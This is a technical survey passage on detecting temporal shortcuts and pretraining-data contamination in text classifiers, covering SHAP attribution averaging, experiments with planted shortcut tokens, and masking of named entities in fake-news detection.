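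Arunkumar and colleagues tried to measure such memory using 429 FOMC statements and minutes from 2000 to 2026. They compared seven modern open models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters with ChronoGPT, a family of smaller models that has one version for the end of each year from 1999 to 2024, trained only on text from before that date. In the "gated" condition, a document from 2015 went to the version whose training text ended in 2014 and so could not include later events.

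In the main memory test, the models received no document and had to answer whether US economic growth was above or below a 2% annual rate in each of 100 quarters from 2000 to 2024. The gated models had an AUROC of 0.48, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, but the ChronoGPT version whose training data ended in 2011 scored 0.60 on the quarters from 2012 onwards, which it could not have read about. Arunkumar and colleagues attribute such scores to prior assumptions about dates and eras. They conclude that a suspect model should be compared with models that cannot know the answers to the same questions, rather than with chance.

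The modern models scored between 0.66 and 0.83, and six of the seven still beat the gated models after a correction for multiple comparisons. This is fairly good evidence that they memorized which years had strong growth. The test could not determine whether they memorized individual quarters, because few years contained both strong and weak ones. The modern models also differ from ChronoGPT in size and amount of training text. The fairest available comparison is with the 2024 version of ChronoGPT, which is small but whose training text could also have covered nearly all the outcomes. No modern model's lead over it remained significant after the correction, so it is unclear whether the larger models memorized more than the small one, or whether the small one memorized any outcomes.

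The team then tested whether memory improves forecasts. They had each model rate FOMC documents on five points, such as the risk of inflation, and added the ratings to a statistical forecast of growth in the current quarter. They made 150 monthly forecasts for 50 quarters. With ratings from models that could have known the outcome, the typical forecast error ranged from 3.4% lower to 0.9% higher than with the gated models' ratings.

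That result does not show that contamination is harmless. With so few quarters, the main test could reliably detect a reduction only if it was at least about 9% to 13%, and the sign of the effect depended on whether 2020 or 2021 was left out. The forecast without text was no better than the average of past growth, so there was little skill to improve on. A text classifier with thousands of test documents would allow a more sensitive test, although documents about the same crisis are not independent.

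The study covers one central bank and two economic outcomes, but its memory test could easily be applied to company failures. The bank could give a pretrained model only a company's name and a year, ask whether the company failed, and compare the answers with those of a model whose training ended earlier. A score well above the older model's would indicate that the pretrained model had memorized outcomes.

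Overlap between the pretraining data and the test period is easier to avoid than to measure. Google pretrained BERT on books and Wikipedia in 2018, so its pretraining data contains nothing about the events of 2020. The tweets and reviews in Alkhalifa and colleagues' experiments mostly date from before 2018, so their tests lacked this protection, and performance may have decayed somewhat faster than they measured. With a newer model, the final test set should contain only documents written after pretraining ended.

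The cutoff date of a model's training data can be hard to establish. The documentation of OLMo-2, a family that includes two of the seven modern models, gives December 2023, but the last FOMC document that Arunkumar and colleagues found in its main pretraining corpus dates from November 2022. They also tried a standard method that infers from a model's word probabilities whether it has read a given text. Among documents of the same type and year, it distinguished those found in the corpus from the others barely better than chance. Instructing a model to ignore later events doesn't solve the problem either. In one experiment they cite, a gap of 52% remained between a model that had received this instruction and one that had no knowledge of those events.

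### Averaging attributions within a period

SHAP explains one prediction at a time, so the auditor needs a summary for each word in each period. Let *a*(*w*, *d*) be the sum of the SHAP values of every occurrence of word *w* in document *d*, including all the pieces into which the tokenizer splits it. If *n* documents from the period contain the word, there are two obvious averages:

- Mean signed attribution: (1/*n*) Σ *a*(*w*, *d*)
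- Mean absolute attribution: (1/*n*) Σ |*a*(*w*, *d*)|

A word's mean signed attribution gives the direction in which it usually pushes the prediction, and its mean absolute attribution measures how strongly it pushes in either direction. Suppose "lockdown" raises the predicted risk by 0.20 in half of the reports and lowers it by 0.20 in the other half, where it appears in phrases such as "recovered after lockdown". Its mean absolute attribution is 0.20, but its mean signed attribution is 0, so a ranking by the signed mean alone would miss it.

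Random errors don't cancel out in the mean absolute attribution. If a word has no effect but sampling adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, its mean absolute attribution will be about 0.04. An auditor who runs fewer model calls per document for one period than for another could mistake the extra noise for the classifier's greater reliance on every word.

The averages above use only documents that contain the word. Averaging over all documents would mix the strength of the word's effect with its frequency. If "pandemic" adds 0.20 whenever it occurs and 20% of training documents contain it, its average over all documents is 0.04. If only 6% of later documents contain it, the average drops to 0.012. On a chart, this drop would look as if the model had nearly stopped using the word, although the model hasn't changed and the word still adds 0.20 whenever it occurs.

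Words need to appear in a minimum number of documents, because attributions averaged over only a few are imprecise. If a word's attributions have a standard deviation of 0.10 across documents, the standard error of their mean is 0.05 with 4 documents and 0.01 with 100. Outcome rates need even more data. When about half the documents have the outcome, the standard error of that rate is 10 percentage points with 25 documents and 5 points with 100. But requiring a word to occur, say, 50 times in both periods would discard the names and crisis terms that went out of use, which the audit is meant to find. It's better to apply the minimum only to the training period when choosing words to examine, and to treat a low count in the later period as a finding. The auditor can also pool a rare word with its near-synonyms.

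The masker, output scale and background documents have to be the same for every period. A word's attribution can also fall for reasons unrelated to its meaning when documents get longer, because the credit for a prediction may be split among more tokens. Thomas and colleagues found that the typical web document became longer over the years. Comparing documents of similar length would reduce the effect of this change on attributions.

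Auditors can either explain one fixed model on documents from several periods or train a new model for each period. A fixed model is the right choice for checking whether an existing classifier relies on outdated words. Separate models indicate which features were useful in each period, but some differences between them come from the randomness of training.

Chen, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *An investigation into the impact of temporality on COVID-19 infection and mortality*, trained separate random forests (averages of many decision trees) to predict infection in 2020, 2021 and 2022, then compared the features' mean Shapley values. Their data were tabular, not text, with 20 features such as age, fever and cough for about a million people in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo. Age, fever and education were among the top five features every year. Runny nose entered the top five only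 in 2021 and sore throat only in 2022, which the team links to new variants of the virus. For death from COVID-19, the top four features every year were age, hospitalisation, respiratory distress and heart disease.

Chen and colleagues also tested models on years later than their training data. Training on an earlier year instead of the test year lowered the random forests' accuracy by an average of 4.4 points for infection and 1.0 point for death. They conclude that a model is robust when a fixed set of features dominates its predictions. The results fit that idea, but two outcomes are little evidence for a general rule. The infection models were also weak, with accuracies between 55% and 62% on data where guessing gives 50%, so their feature rankings may not mean much. Accuracy also didn't always fall as the gap between training and test years grew. A logistic regression trained on 2020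 data was 61% accurate on 2022 data, while one trained on 2021 data was 59% accurate.

Sore throat may be a valid cue even though its ranking shifts. If a new variant causes sore throats, a model for 2022 should use them. Attributions show only which cues a model relies on, so judging whether it should rely on them requires outcome data.

### Comparing attributions with outcomes

For each word, the auditor needs four numbers per period: how many documents contain the word, the outcome rate among those documents, the outcome rate among all documents, and the word's mean attribution. The invented example below applies the bank's classifier, unchanged, to two periods. For simplicity, 40% of companies fail in each.

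| Word | Period | Documents with the word | Failures among them | Mean SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "pandemic" | Training | 400 of 2,000 | 280 (70%) | +0.20 |
| "pandemic" | Later | 60 of 1,000 | 21 (35%) | +0.20 |
| "delayed" | Training | 300 of 2,000 | 183 (61%) | +0.12 |
| "delayed" | Later | 150 of 1,000 | 89 (59%) | +0.12 |

In training, companies whose reports mentioned the pandemic failed far more often than average, so a higher predicted risk was justified. In the later period they failed slightly less often than average, but the model still adds 0.20 to each company's predicted probability of failure, which amounts to 12 extra predicted failures over 60 documents. If the model judges the rest of each text correctly on average, it predicts 33 failures among these companies, but only 21 occur.

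The attribution of "delayed" is just as constant, but the failure rate among texts containing it also stays near 60%, so these results give no reason for the model to stop using it. "Pandemic" is the suspected proxy because its attribution stayed the same while its link with failure disappeared.

Sixty documents are enough to show that the link weakened, because the 95% confidence interval for the later failure rate, about 24% to 48%, is well below 70%. But the interval includes 40%, so the data don't show that the link reversed.

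A change in the failure rate could also reflect the other words in those reports. For example, later reports that mention the pandemic may mostly describe companies with large cash reserves. To check this, the auditor can subtract the attribution of "pandemic" from each report's predicted risk, then match the report with others that lack the word and have the same predicted risk as the remainder. If the attribution of 0.20 were still accurate, companies that mention the pandemic would fail about 20 percentage points more often than their matches.

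Some words do little harm even though their link to the outcome has changed. If "furlough" predicted failure in 2020 and no longer does, but its attribution is close to zero, it is a proxy that the model did not learn to use as a shortcut. If a new word is associated with failure in the later period but has almost no attribution, the classifier is making little use of a helpful predictor, and retraining on recent documents would be a better remedy than masking.

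This comparison does not detect outcome leakage. If reports sometimes mention that a court has appointed administrators, that phrase will predict failure in every year, and its link to failure will look even more stable than that of "delayed". Only someone who reads the documents and knows when each sentence was written can recognise the leak.

If an auditor tests 2,000 words at the usual 5% level, about 100 will appear to have changed by chance even if none did. Correcting for multiple comparisons reduces these false positives, and so does checking the flagged words on another period. The auditor also needs that period to test the classifier after removing words, because the documents used to choose those words will make the removal look more effective than it is.

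### Changing the words and retraining

Near-synonyms can share attribution, so the auditor has to remove "pandemic", "covid", "coronavirus" and "lockdown" together and measure how the predictions change. Chew and colleagues listed each word's nearest neighbours in the model's internal representation before and after training, and their method can help assemble such a group. The list from before training is safer to use because the later one can also contain words that the classifier has only learned to associate with the same outcome, as when "flawed" became a neighbour of "movie".

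Replacing names and dates is better than deleting them because the edited text remains ordinary prose, which avoids the side effects of mask tokens. Changing "2020" to "2023" throughout a report does not alter the company's debts, so a large change in predicted risk means the model responds to the year itself. A single substitute can have its own associations, so it is sensible to try several and average the results.

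Edits of this kind show what the existing model relies on. Testing whether a classifier would do better without the words requires masking them in the training data and retraining. Researchers have tried this with volatile tokens in investor posts and, guided by SHAP, in clinical notes. A good result would be a slightly lower score in the training period and a higher one later. If neither score changes, the retrained model may rely on another proxy for the same period, which a second round of attributions can identify. Retraining several times with different random starting parameters also helps distinguish a real improvement from chance.

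All of these tests need a comparison with random words. Masking words in any 20% of documents will shift some predictions, and masking during training can make a model more robust even if the masked words were harmless. The auditor can draw, say, 50 sets of random words that occur about as often as the suspects in each period, and test each set the same way. If removing the suspects improves the later score more than removing nearly any of the random sets does, the improvement probably comes from those words. Arunkumar and colleagues used a similar control for their forecasts, shifting the 2024 ChronoGPT's ratings in time so that they no longer matched the right quarters. The real ratings beat 92% of the shifted ones, just short of the usual standard of evidence.

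The overall score may barely change even when the remedy works. In the invented example, only 6% of later documents contain "pandemic", so correcting their predictions can change accuracy by at most six percentage points. If the model overstates these companies' risk by 0.20 on average, subtracting 0.20 from each of their predictions lowers their Brier score by 0.04, a considerable improvement, but lowers the score across all 1,000 documents by only 0.0024. The main result should therefore be the score on documents that contain the suspected words, with the overall score beside it.

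### Stability across datasets

Auditors without dated documents sometimes compare datasets instead of periods. *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Sridhar and colleagues, 2022) develops a test of this kind. The team first extracted the words that most influenced a classifier's predictions. For this they used not SHAP but the model's attention scores, which are the weights a language model uses to combine information from different tokens. They also tried Integrated Gradients as an alternative. A penalty for rare words limited the number of listed words that scored highly in only a few sentences.

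The team next compared each word's importance across datasets for the same task. A word like "great" should matter in reviews of any product, so a word that is important in one dataset but not in another is suspect. They then replaced each suspect word with similar words. They treated the original as genuine if its replacement was about as important to the model, and as spurious if the importance dropped. In the team's experiments, masking the spurious words and retraining made the classifiers more robust.

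The test suits shortcuts that arise from one dataset's subject matter, but it could miss era-specific ones. If both datasets come from 2020, "pandemic" may be important in both and pass as genuine. It may also pass the replacement test, because "coronavirus" predicted the same outcomes that year. A good cue could also fail the comparison because it applies to only one kind of product. For example, "leaks" signals a fault in a kettle review but rarely appears in film reviews.

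For a temporal audit, the two datasets should come from the same source but from different years. The replacement test would also need to change. The auditor would check whether "coronavirus" or "pandemic" is still associated with failure in the later documents, rather than whether "coronavirus" is as important to the model as "pandemic".

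## Testing SHAP on shortcuts that are already known

An audit can only alter and retest the words its attributions highlight, so a shortcut that SHAP misses will usually stay in the model. To measure how often this happens, researchers need classifiers whose shortcuts they already know. They can use a model simple enough to read directly, or plant a shortcut in the training data and check that the model has learned it. Few of these tests have applied SHAP itself to text. Others used related attribution methods, and some of the evidence against attributions comes from experiments on images.

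### News outlets as a shortcut

NELA-GT-2019 collects 1.12 million articles that 260 news sources published in 2019. It rates each source as reliable, mixed or unreliable, using seven fact-checking websites, and gives every article the rating of its source. An accurate story from an unreliable site therefore counts as unreliable, and a classifier can do well by recognising the publisher.

Bašić, Fuckner and Wiggers, in *Explainable Misinformation Detection from Text*, left out the mixed sources and trained two classifiers on 10,000 articles. DistilBERT is a smaller version of BERT. The other classifier was a logistic regression on 30,000 words and phrases of up to three words, and its coefficients can be read directly. The team tested both on shuffled articles and on articles from sources that were absent from the training data:

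| Classifier | Accuracy, shuffled articles | Accuracy, unseen sources |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 83.8% | 74.5% |
| DistilBERT | 91.3% | 75.4% |

DistilBERT's lead shrank from more than seven points to one, so most of it probably came from recognising sources.

The team then computed SHAP values for the logistic regression and compared two rankings of its features, one by mean absolute SHAP value and one by coefficient size. The top 50 features in the two rankings had 18 in common. These included "president trump", "obama", "apos", which is probably a remnant of HTML code, and "read more", which looks like the label of a link.

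But SHAP's top 50 lacked nearly all the outlet names that ranked highly by coefficient, such as "ap", "natural news", "breitbart" and "cnn". The only one it included was "tass", the Russian news agency, which ranked 30th by SHAP and 3rd by coefficient. It also lacked "2019 at", which is probably part of a date stamp and would be useless on articles from any other year. Of the 32 features that were in the top 50 only by SHAP, 20 were function words or combinations of them, including "the", which ranked 6,557th by coefficient. Bašić and colleagues concluded that SHAP might not be suitable for text.

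### How averaging hides rare names

The function words suggest that the averaging is the main problem. Suppose "natural news" has a weight of 5 and a value of 0.2 in 1% of articles and 0 in the rest. The formula for linear models, weight times deviation from the average, gives it an attribution of 0.99 in the articles that contain it and −0.01 in the others. Its mean absolute attribution is therefore about 0.02. Suppose "the" has a weight of only 0.5, but its value typically differs from the average by 0.06. Its mean absolute attribution is 0.03, so it ranks above "natural news".

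Bašić and colleagues appear to have averaged over all articles in this way. If so, their comparison is evidence against a common method of summarising SHAP values, but it doesn't show whether the values for single articles are wrong. Averaging only over the articles that contain each phrase would put "natural news" far ahead, at 0.99 against 0.03. An era-specific name is likely to be rare in a collection that covers many years, so the choice of which articles to average over matters a lot for a temporal audit.

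The team also noticed that the same word was sometimes the top contributor to "reliable" in one article and to "unreliable" in another. The formula for linear models allows this, because a word's attribution changes sign when an article uses the word less than average. The team calls it impossible, presumably because each coefficient has only one sign.

For DistilBERT, the researchers had no coefficients to compare with, so they read several dozen explanations. Function words were prominent, and in one article 10 of the top 20 features were punctuation marks. In an article about figure skating, the word "skating" counted towards "unreliable" in the title and towards "reliable" in the first sentence. The model seems unlikely to have made this reversal. It could come from the Partition explainer, which may stop before separating a word from its neighbours. The function words may be a correct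 finding, though, because a model could use them to recognise an outlet's style.

### Planting a word and measuring its SHAP value

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, planted shortcuts in Yelp reviews rated one to five stars. They removed the word "honestly" from the data, then inserted it into all five-star reviews, 75% of four-star reviews, and so on down to none of the one-star reviews. In other versions, they inserted one of 15 phrases with a similar meaning, such as "frankly speaking", or a sentence naming the country or city where the author wrote the review. Higher-rated reviews were more likely to name a country, and lower-rated ones a city. A second test set reversed each link, so "honestly" was most common in one-star reviews.

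The team fine-tuned BERT on each version and computed SHAP values for 100 test reviews. In the table, macro F1 is the average F1 score across the five ratings, and the SHAP columns give the average attribution of the planted tokens towards five stars. For the last column, the team inserted the shortcut less consistently in the training data.

| Planted text | Macro F1, usual link | Macro F1, reversed link | SHAP, strongest link | SHAP, weaker link |
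|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Honestly" | 0.625 | 0.314 | 1.58 | 0.53 |
| One of 15 similar phrases | 0.634 | 0.431 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| Country name | 0.652 | 0.318 | 0.19 | 0.16 |

SHAP gave every planted text the right sign, and the attribution fell when the link was weaker. It also reflected the failure of AFR, a remedy that retrains BERT's last layer with more weight on under-represented examples. AFR barely changed the drop in macro F1 for "honestly" (0.309 instead of 0.310), and the SHAP value was still 1.51.

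However, comparing different shortcuts by their SHAP values would be misleading. The country and city names did as much damage as "honestly", but a country name had only about an eighth of the attribution that "honestly" had. This is partly because every review in that version named either a country or a city, and city names pushed the other way, by −0.11. Averaging over tokens may also understate names that the tokenizer splits into pieces.

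These averages don't show how often "honestly" was the top token in a review. The average for all other tokens was close to zero, but some of them could still have had large attributions, because positive and negative values cancel out. So the experiment is good evidence that SHAP responds to a planted word, but it doesn't give a detection rate.

### How often other methods find the planted tokens

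Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, measured detection rates, though not for SHAP. They added artificial tokens to two sets of film reviews and a set of Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. In the simplest version, one token determined the label. In another, the token counted only if a second token was present, and in a third, the label depended on the order of two tokens. Real shortcuts can also depend on combinations of tokens. Earlier studies had found that sentiment classifiers largely ignore the rest of a review if it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10", and none of those words alone indicates a bad film.

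The trained models classified at least 99.7% of the artificial test examples correctly, while models trained on the original data scored 50%. The planted tokens were therefore what the models relied on, and a good attribution method should have put them at the top. Precision here is the share of the top-ranked tokens that were planted, counting one token for the simple shortcut and two for the others. The ranges for BERT cover the three datasets:

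| Method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.99 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.96–1.00 |
| LIME, 3,000 masked texts | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.71–0.78 |
| Integrated Gradients, mask-token baseline | 0.69–0.99 | 0.50–0.62 | 0.47–0.71 |
| Gradient × input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–0.58 | 0.31–0.50 |

The gradient norm measures how strongly the output reacts to a tiny change in a token's numerical representation, whatever the direction. Gradient × input multiplies the same gradient by the representation, which gives a signed score. The ranking did not hold for an LSTM, a type of recurrent network. On the LSTM, gradient × input found all the single-token shortcuts, while the gradient norm had a precision of only about 0.5 on two-token shortcuts. All these figures come from one training run per model.

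LIME is the closest of the four to SHAP, because both run the classifier on masked texts and fit or average the results. Like LIME, SHAP would probably find nearly all single-word shortcuts in BERT and miss some tokens of longer ones. Exact Shapley values should do well on pairs, since two tokens that only have an effect together receive equal shares. But SHAP has to estimate these values from a limited number of masked texts, and LIME became clearly less precise when it had only 100.

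Artificial tokens that perfectly predict the label are easy to detect. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2025) instead used actors' names, which resemble the politicians' names in news data. The study inserted one actor into positive film reviews and another into negative ones, then trained GPT-2, an early generative language model, to classify the reviews. Although the inserted names occurred in only 0.3% of about 25,000 training reviews, replacing the original name with the actor associated with the opposite label lowered accuracy by an average of 33 points. When the names occurred in 1% of training reviews, the model misclassified nearly every review with the misleading actor.

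The team traced the effect inside the model by replacing the internal signals produced by the actor's name with those from a random name. The shortcut depended mainly on a few attention heads in the last layers. Attention heads move information from one token's position to another, and these heads attended strongly to the name and pushed the output towards a label. The team used this finding to build an attribution method, Head-based Token Attribution (HTA), which scores each token by the label information these heads take from it.

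They compared the scores of the planted name with those of random names in the same reviews. Measured by AUROC, HTA and LIME separated the planted name from the random ones about equally well, and both did better than Integrated Gradients. HTA left a wider gap between the two groups of scores, which makes it easier to choose a threshold, and it needed one run of the model where LIME needed 3,000. With the heads switched off, the misleading names lowered accuracy by an average of 6 points instead of 30, and accuracy on the original reviews barely changed. This confirms that the heads carried most of the shortcut. But the experiment covers only one kind of shortcut, and the comparison did not include SHAP.

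*Reasoning Stabilization Point* (Dhayalkar, 2026), a smaller follow-up, looks at when models learn a shortcut. Dhayalkar put a label-specific token in front of 80% of the training examples and tracked the token's share of the total attribution over five rounds of training. The share peaked at about the third round, while accuracy on clean examples stayed high. However, the attributions came from gradient × input, the least precise method for BERT in the table above, and the models were close relatives of BERT.

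Larger language models learn planted shortcuts too. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models, and the one with 13 billion parameters did worse than BERT when the link with "honestly" was reversed. Its macro F1 fell from 0.723 to 0.161, while that of the 7-billion-parameter model fell only from 0.514 to 0.472. The team ran SHAP only on BERT and AFR, so the results do not show whether SHAP would have found the word in the larger models.

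### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

In all these experiments, the researchers knew which tokens to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when the user doesn't know what the shortcut is, in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained image classifiers for hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog breeds. In some training sets, one class carried a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background, and the models learned to rely on it. They explained the predictions with the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and two other gradient methods, but did not test SHAP.

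When an image contained the tag, the attribution maps usually highlighted it, even for models that didn't rely on it, which would be a false alarm. The blur was hard to detect even for someone looking for it. When the images contained no tag or stripes, the maps showed no usable sign that the model relied on either.

The team also asked 200 people, half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Without a warning about possible shortcuts, participants who saw explanations were more cautious about the defective model but did not reject it. They gave it a median of 3, compared with 4 for those who saw only predictions. Among participants who were warned, those who used attribution maps still gave it a median of 3. Only those who used a concept-based method, which tests whether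 a model responds to a concept the user has defined, rejected the model, with a median of 2.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the explanations contain more information than people can see. For each planted artefact, they trained 100 image models that relied on it and 100 that did not. They then used another classifier to predict, from an explanation, which kind of model had produced it. On a dataset of simple shapes, this classifier was right for 72% to 83% of attribution maps, compared with 50% for guessing. It also did better than chance on images without the artefact.

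This is good evidence against the claim that attributions contain no trace of an unknown shortcut. But the classifier learned from models with the same artefact, and an auditor can't build those models without already suspecting the artefact. A temporal audit can partly avoid this problem by comparing classifiers trained on different periods, because the auditor doesn't have to decide beforehand which words to inspect.

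Text also has an advantage over images, because an auditor can collect the attributions of every word across thousands of documents and read them as a list. The participants in the dog study judged a model from the explanations without such a list, and they could not edit the images and run the model again. Removing words and rerunning the model can clear up the false alarms that Adebayo and colleagues found, since removing a word that the model ignores won't change its predictions. But an auditor won't test a shortcut that is missing from the list, so the result from Adebayo and colleagues still applies to choosing which words to test, at least for shortcuts that are hard to see in a list of tokens.

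### What an attribution cannot establish by itself

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) raises a more general, theoretical objection. It proves that no rule based only on attributions can be guaranteed to do better than random guessing at inferring how a sufficiently flexible model, such as an ordinary neural network, would respond if a feature changed.

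The theorem covers all methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Lundberg and Lee call completeness "local accuracy". Linearity means that if a model only adds up separate effects of its features, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's effect.

Suppose a classifier predicts a risk of 0.50 for a company report with neither "lockdown" nor "grant", 0.70 with either word alone, and 0.50 with both. In a report with both, "lockdown" raises the risk by 0.20 if it is added first and lowers it by 0.20 if it is added second. SHAP averages the two orders, so "lockdown" gets a value of 0, as does "grant". Yet deleting either word would raise the predicted risk by 0.20. A classifier that ignores both words would also give them values of 0, so the SHAP values for this report cannot distinguish the two classifiers.

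The proof assumes that the user sees the attributions for only one example and that the rule must work for every model in the class. It also assumes that the features can take more than a few values, whereas a masked token is either present or absent. Bilodeau and colleagues also found that these methods can fail on average, not only in the worst case, both in theory for a distribution of polynomial models and in experiments on eight tabular and image datasets.

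They advise defining the question precisely and then running the model many times on altered inputs. An audit that ends by changing the suspicious words and measuring the predictions already does this, and uses SHAP only to choose which words to test. Averaging SHAP values over many documents also helps with that choice. In a report that mentions "lockdown" but not "grant", the SHAP value of "lockdown" is 0.20, so the word would still stand out in its average.

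The audit uses SHAP because it can shortlist redundant words, which are missed by deleting one word at a time, though the shortlist may be incomplete. For a word that acts alone, deletion is the simpler test. Deleting each word of a 200-word report in turn takes about 200 runs, fewer than the Partition explainer's default limit.

### Credit spread over related words

SHAP divides credit among redundant words in the same document, such as "pandemic" and "coronavirus", so each can look unimportant. Credit is also divided across documents when a shortcut has many forms. If reviewers use 15 phrases equally often and to the same effect, an average over all documents gives each phrase only a fifteenth of the total.

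*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) presents this as a basic limit of scoring features one by one. It proves that such scores cannot represent some very simple functions, even when the data contain only one group of correlated features. It also proves a positive result for methods that score groups of features, and this approach is the best answer to the problem. For crisis vocabulary, that means scoring or masking near-synonyms together. A synonym missing from the group still keeps its share of the credit. If masking the group changes the predictions much less than expected, that suggests the group is incomplete.

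### Masked texts that the model has never seen

SHAP measures how a classifier responds to texts with many words missing, and the classifier may respond differently to ordinary prose. Bastings and colleagues found that LIME was more precise in almost all settings when it replaced words with the unknown token instead of the mask token. On short film reviews with a two-token shortcut, precision was 0.88 with the unknown token and 0.62 with the mask token. They suggest this is because BERT's fine-tuning data contains unknown tokens but no mask tokens. Deleting words gave worse results on average than replacing them.

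The SHAP package uses the mask token by default, so this finding probably matters for SHAP too. An auditor can compute the attributions with two maskers and keep any word that ranks high with either. That makes the list longer, but the later intervention will remove the false alarms. The auditor can check SHAP more directly by planting a test word in a copy of their own training data and retraining the model. If SHAP does not find a word that the retrained model demonstrably uses, the auditor needs to change the masker or the number of model calls.

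### Order, style and length

Some shortcuts depend on the order of words rather than on any particular word. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if "surgery" comes before "review", 0 if it comes after, and 0.5 if either word is missing. SHAP gives each word 0.25 in the first case and −0.25 in the second. Both words will have a high mean absolute attribution, but their signed average will be zero if the two orders are equally common. The scores don't show that order matters, but swapping the words and rerunning the model would.

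Shortcuts based on style are harder to detect, because a style can involve most of a document. Zhou and colleagues had a language model rewrite reviews so that some ratings were paired with Shakespeare's style and others with Hemingway's. When they reversed the pairing, BERT's macro F1 on Yelp fell from 0.605 to 0.271. They did not compute SHAP values for this shortcut. If a style raised the predicted probability by 0.40 and SHAP spread this evenly over 100 function words and punctuation marks, each would receive only 0.004, and an auditor could mistake these values for noise.

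Rewriting documents in another style while keeping their content is a better test, and it needs no attributions. But the rewriting may also change the content. Zhou and colleagues concede that middling reviews may no longer deserve their original rating after rewriting. A lower score on test data can also point to a reliance on style, as it did with unseen news sources, but the score alone does not identify the cause.

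How document length affects the attributions depends on the masker. Suppose a classifier gives long reports a risk of 0.60 and short ones 0.40, whatever they contain. If the masker replaces every token with a mask token, a fully masked long report is just as long and still gets 0.60, so the whole effect is in the base value and none of it is attributed to tokens. If the masker deletes tokens, the empty text gets 0.40, and SHAP divides the remaining 0.20 among hundreds of words. An auditor who uses mask tokens can detect this shortcut by plotting the base value against document length. With deletion, the auditor can learn more by cutting long reports to the length of short ones and comparing the predictions than by examining the attributions.

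## News classifiers that use politicians' names

Fake-news datasets contain stories about whoever was in the news at the time, so politicians' names easily become era-specific proxies. Murayama and colleagues use the term "diachronic bias" for when a detector misjudges news about certain people or organisations because its training data come from a particular period. Researchers have tried masking the names and training a second model to capture their influence. When the training and test data came from the same source, each remedy raised accuracy or macro F1 on later news by at most about three percentage points.

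### Counting which phrases lean towards a label

Murayama and colleagues compared four English datasets:

| Dataset | Content | Period | Real | Fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiFC | Headlines rated by fact-checkers | 2007–2015 | 3,803 | 4,058 |
| Horne17 | Articles on the US presidential election | 2016 | 128 | 123 |
| Celebrity | Articles about celebrities | 2016–2017 | 250 | 250 |
| Constraint | Social media posts about COVID-19 | 2020 | 5,600 | 5,100 |

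For every two-word phrase *w* and label *l*, they calculated the local mutual information:

LMI(*w*, *l*) = p(*w*, *l*) × log[ p(*l*|*w*) / p(*l*) ]

Here p(*l*|*w*) is the share of the phrase's occurrences that have the label, and p(*l*) is the same share for all phrases together. The logarithm is zero when the two shares are equal. The first factor, p(*w*, *l*), is the share of all phrase occurrences that are this phrase with this label, so common phrases rank higher. In MultiFC, 64% of the occurrences of "health care" are in fake items, compared with 81% for the governor's name, "scott walker", but "health care" ranks higher for the fake label because it is more common.

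In MultiFC, "hillary clinton" occurred mostly in fake headlines, and "mitt romney" and "john mccain" mostly in real ones. The form of a name mattered too. In Horne17, "donald trump" ranked highest for the fake label, but 94% of the occurrences of "mr. trump" were in real articles. "Mr." is probably some newspapers' house style, in which case the phrase mainly indicates the publisher.

### Replacing names with offices

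The team used a program that recognises named entities (people, places and organisations) and tested five ways of masking them before training BERT:

- Deletion removes all named entities.
- Type labels replace each entity with its kind, such as "PER" for a person.
- WikiD replaces only people, using the office they hold according to the open database Wikidata, or their occupation if it lists no office.
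- WikiD with deletion also removes all other entities.
- WikiD with type labels also replaces all other entities with their kind.

WikiD replaces both "Barack Obama" in 2015 and "Donald Trump" in 2020 with "President of the United States". The team used dated copies of Wikidata to get the offices right, but this didn't always work. In a post from 2020, India's prime minister Narendra Modi became "Chief Minister of Gujarat", an office he had left in 2014. For the articles on the 2016 election, the team used a copy from January 2018, so Trump probably appeared as president while he was still a candidate.

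The table gives the accuracy of each variant in five of the tests. An arrow separates the training data from the test data.

| Masking | MultiFC, random split | MultiFC, 2012–2015 → 2016–2018 | MultiFC → Constraint | Celebrity → Constraint | MultiFC → Celebrity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.681 | 0.639 | 0.530 | 0.583 | 0.660 |
| Deletion | 0.656 | 0.659 | 0.664 | 0.763 | 0.590 |
| Type labels | 0.659 | 0.639 | 0.680 | 0.568 | 0.600 |
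| WikiD | 0.675 | 0.664 | 0.689 | 0.724 | 0.590 |
| WikiD, deletion | 0.660 | 0.671 | 0.669 | 0.663 | 0.660 |
| WikiD, type labels | 0.660 | 0.644 | 0.667 | 0.598 | 0.520 |

Masking usually lowered accuracy slightly on random splits. The exception was Constraint, where WikiD raised it from 0.960 to 0.967. Accuracy fell more on Horne17 and Celebrity, by up to 11 points, but those test sets have only about 50 and 100 articles, so a single article changes accuracy by one or two points.

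WikiD raised accuracy in nine of the 12 pairs of different training and test datasets, and six of these gains were statistically significant. The other three pairs all had Celebrity as the test set, where few of the Wikidata labels matched those in the training data. Without masking, the model trained on MultiFC was hardly better on Constraint than one that labels every post real, which would score 0.52.

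The test that showed a 16-point gain changed the subject as well as the period, so the split of MultiFC by year is a better guide. On that split, WikiD with deletion gained 3.2 points and WikiD alone gained 2.5, while the other variants had no significant effect.

### Training a second model to absorb the names

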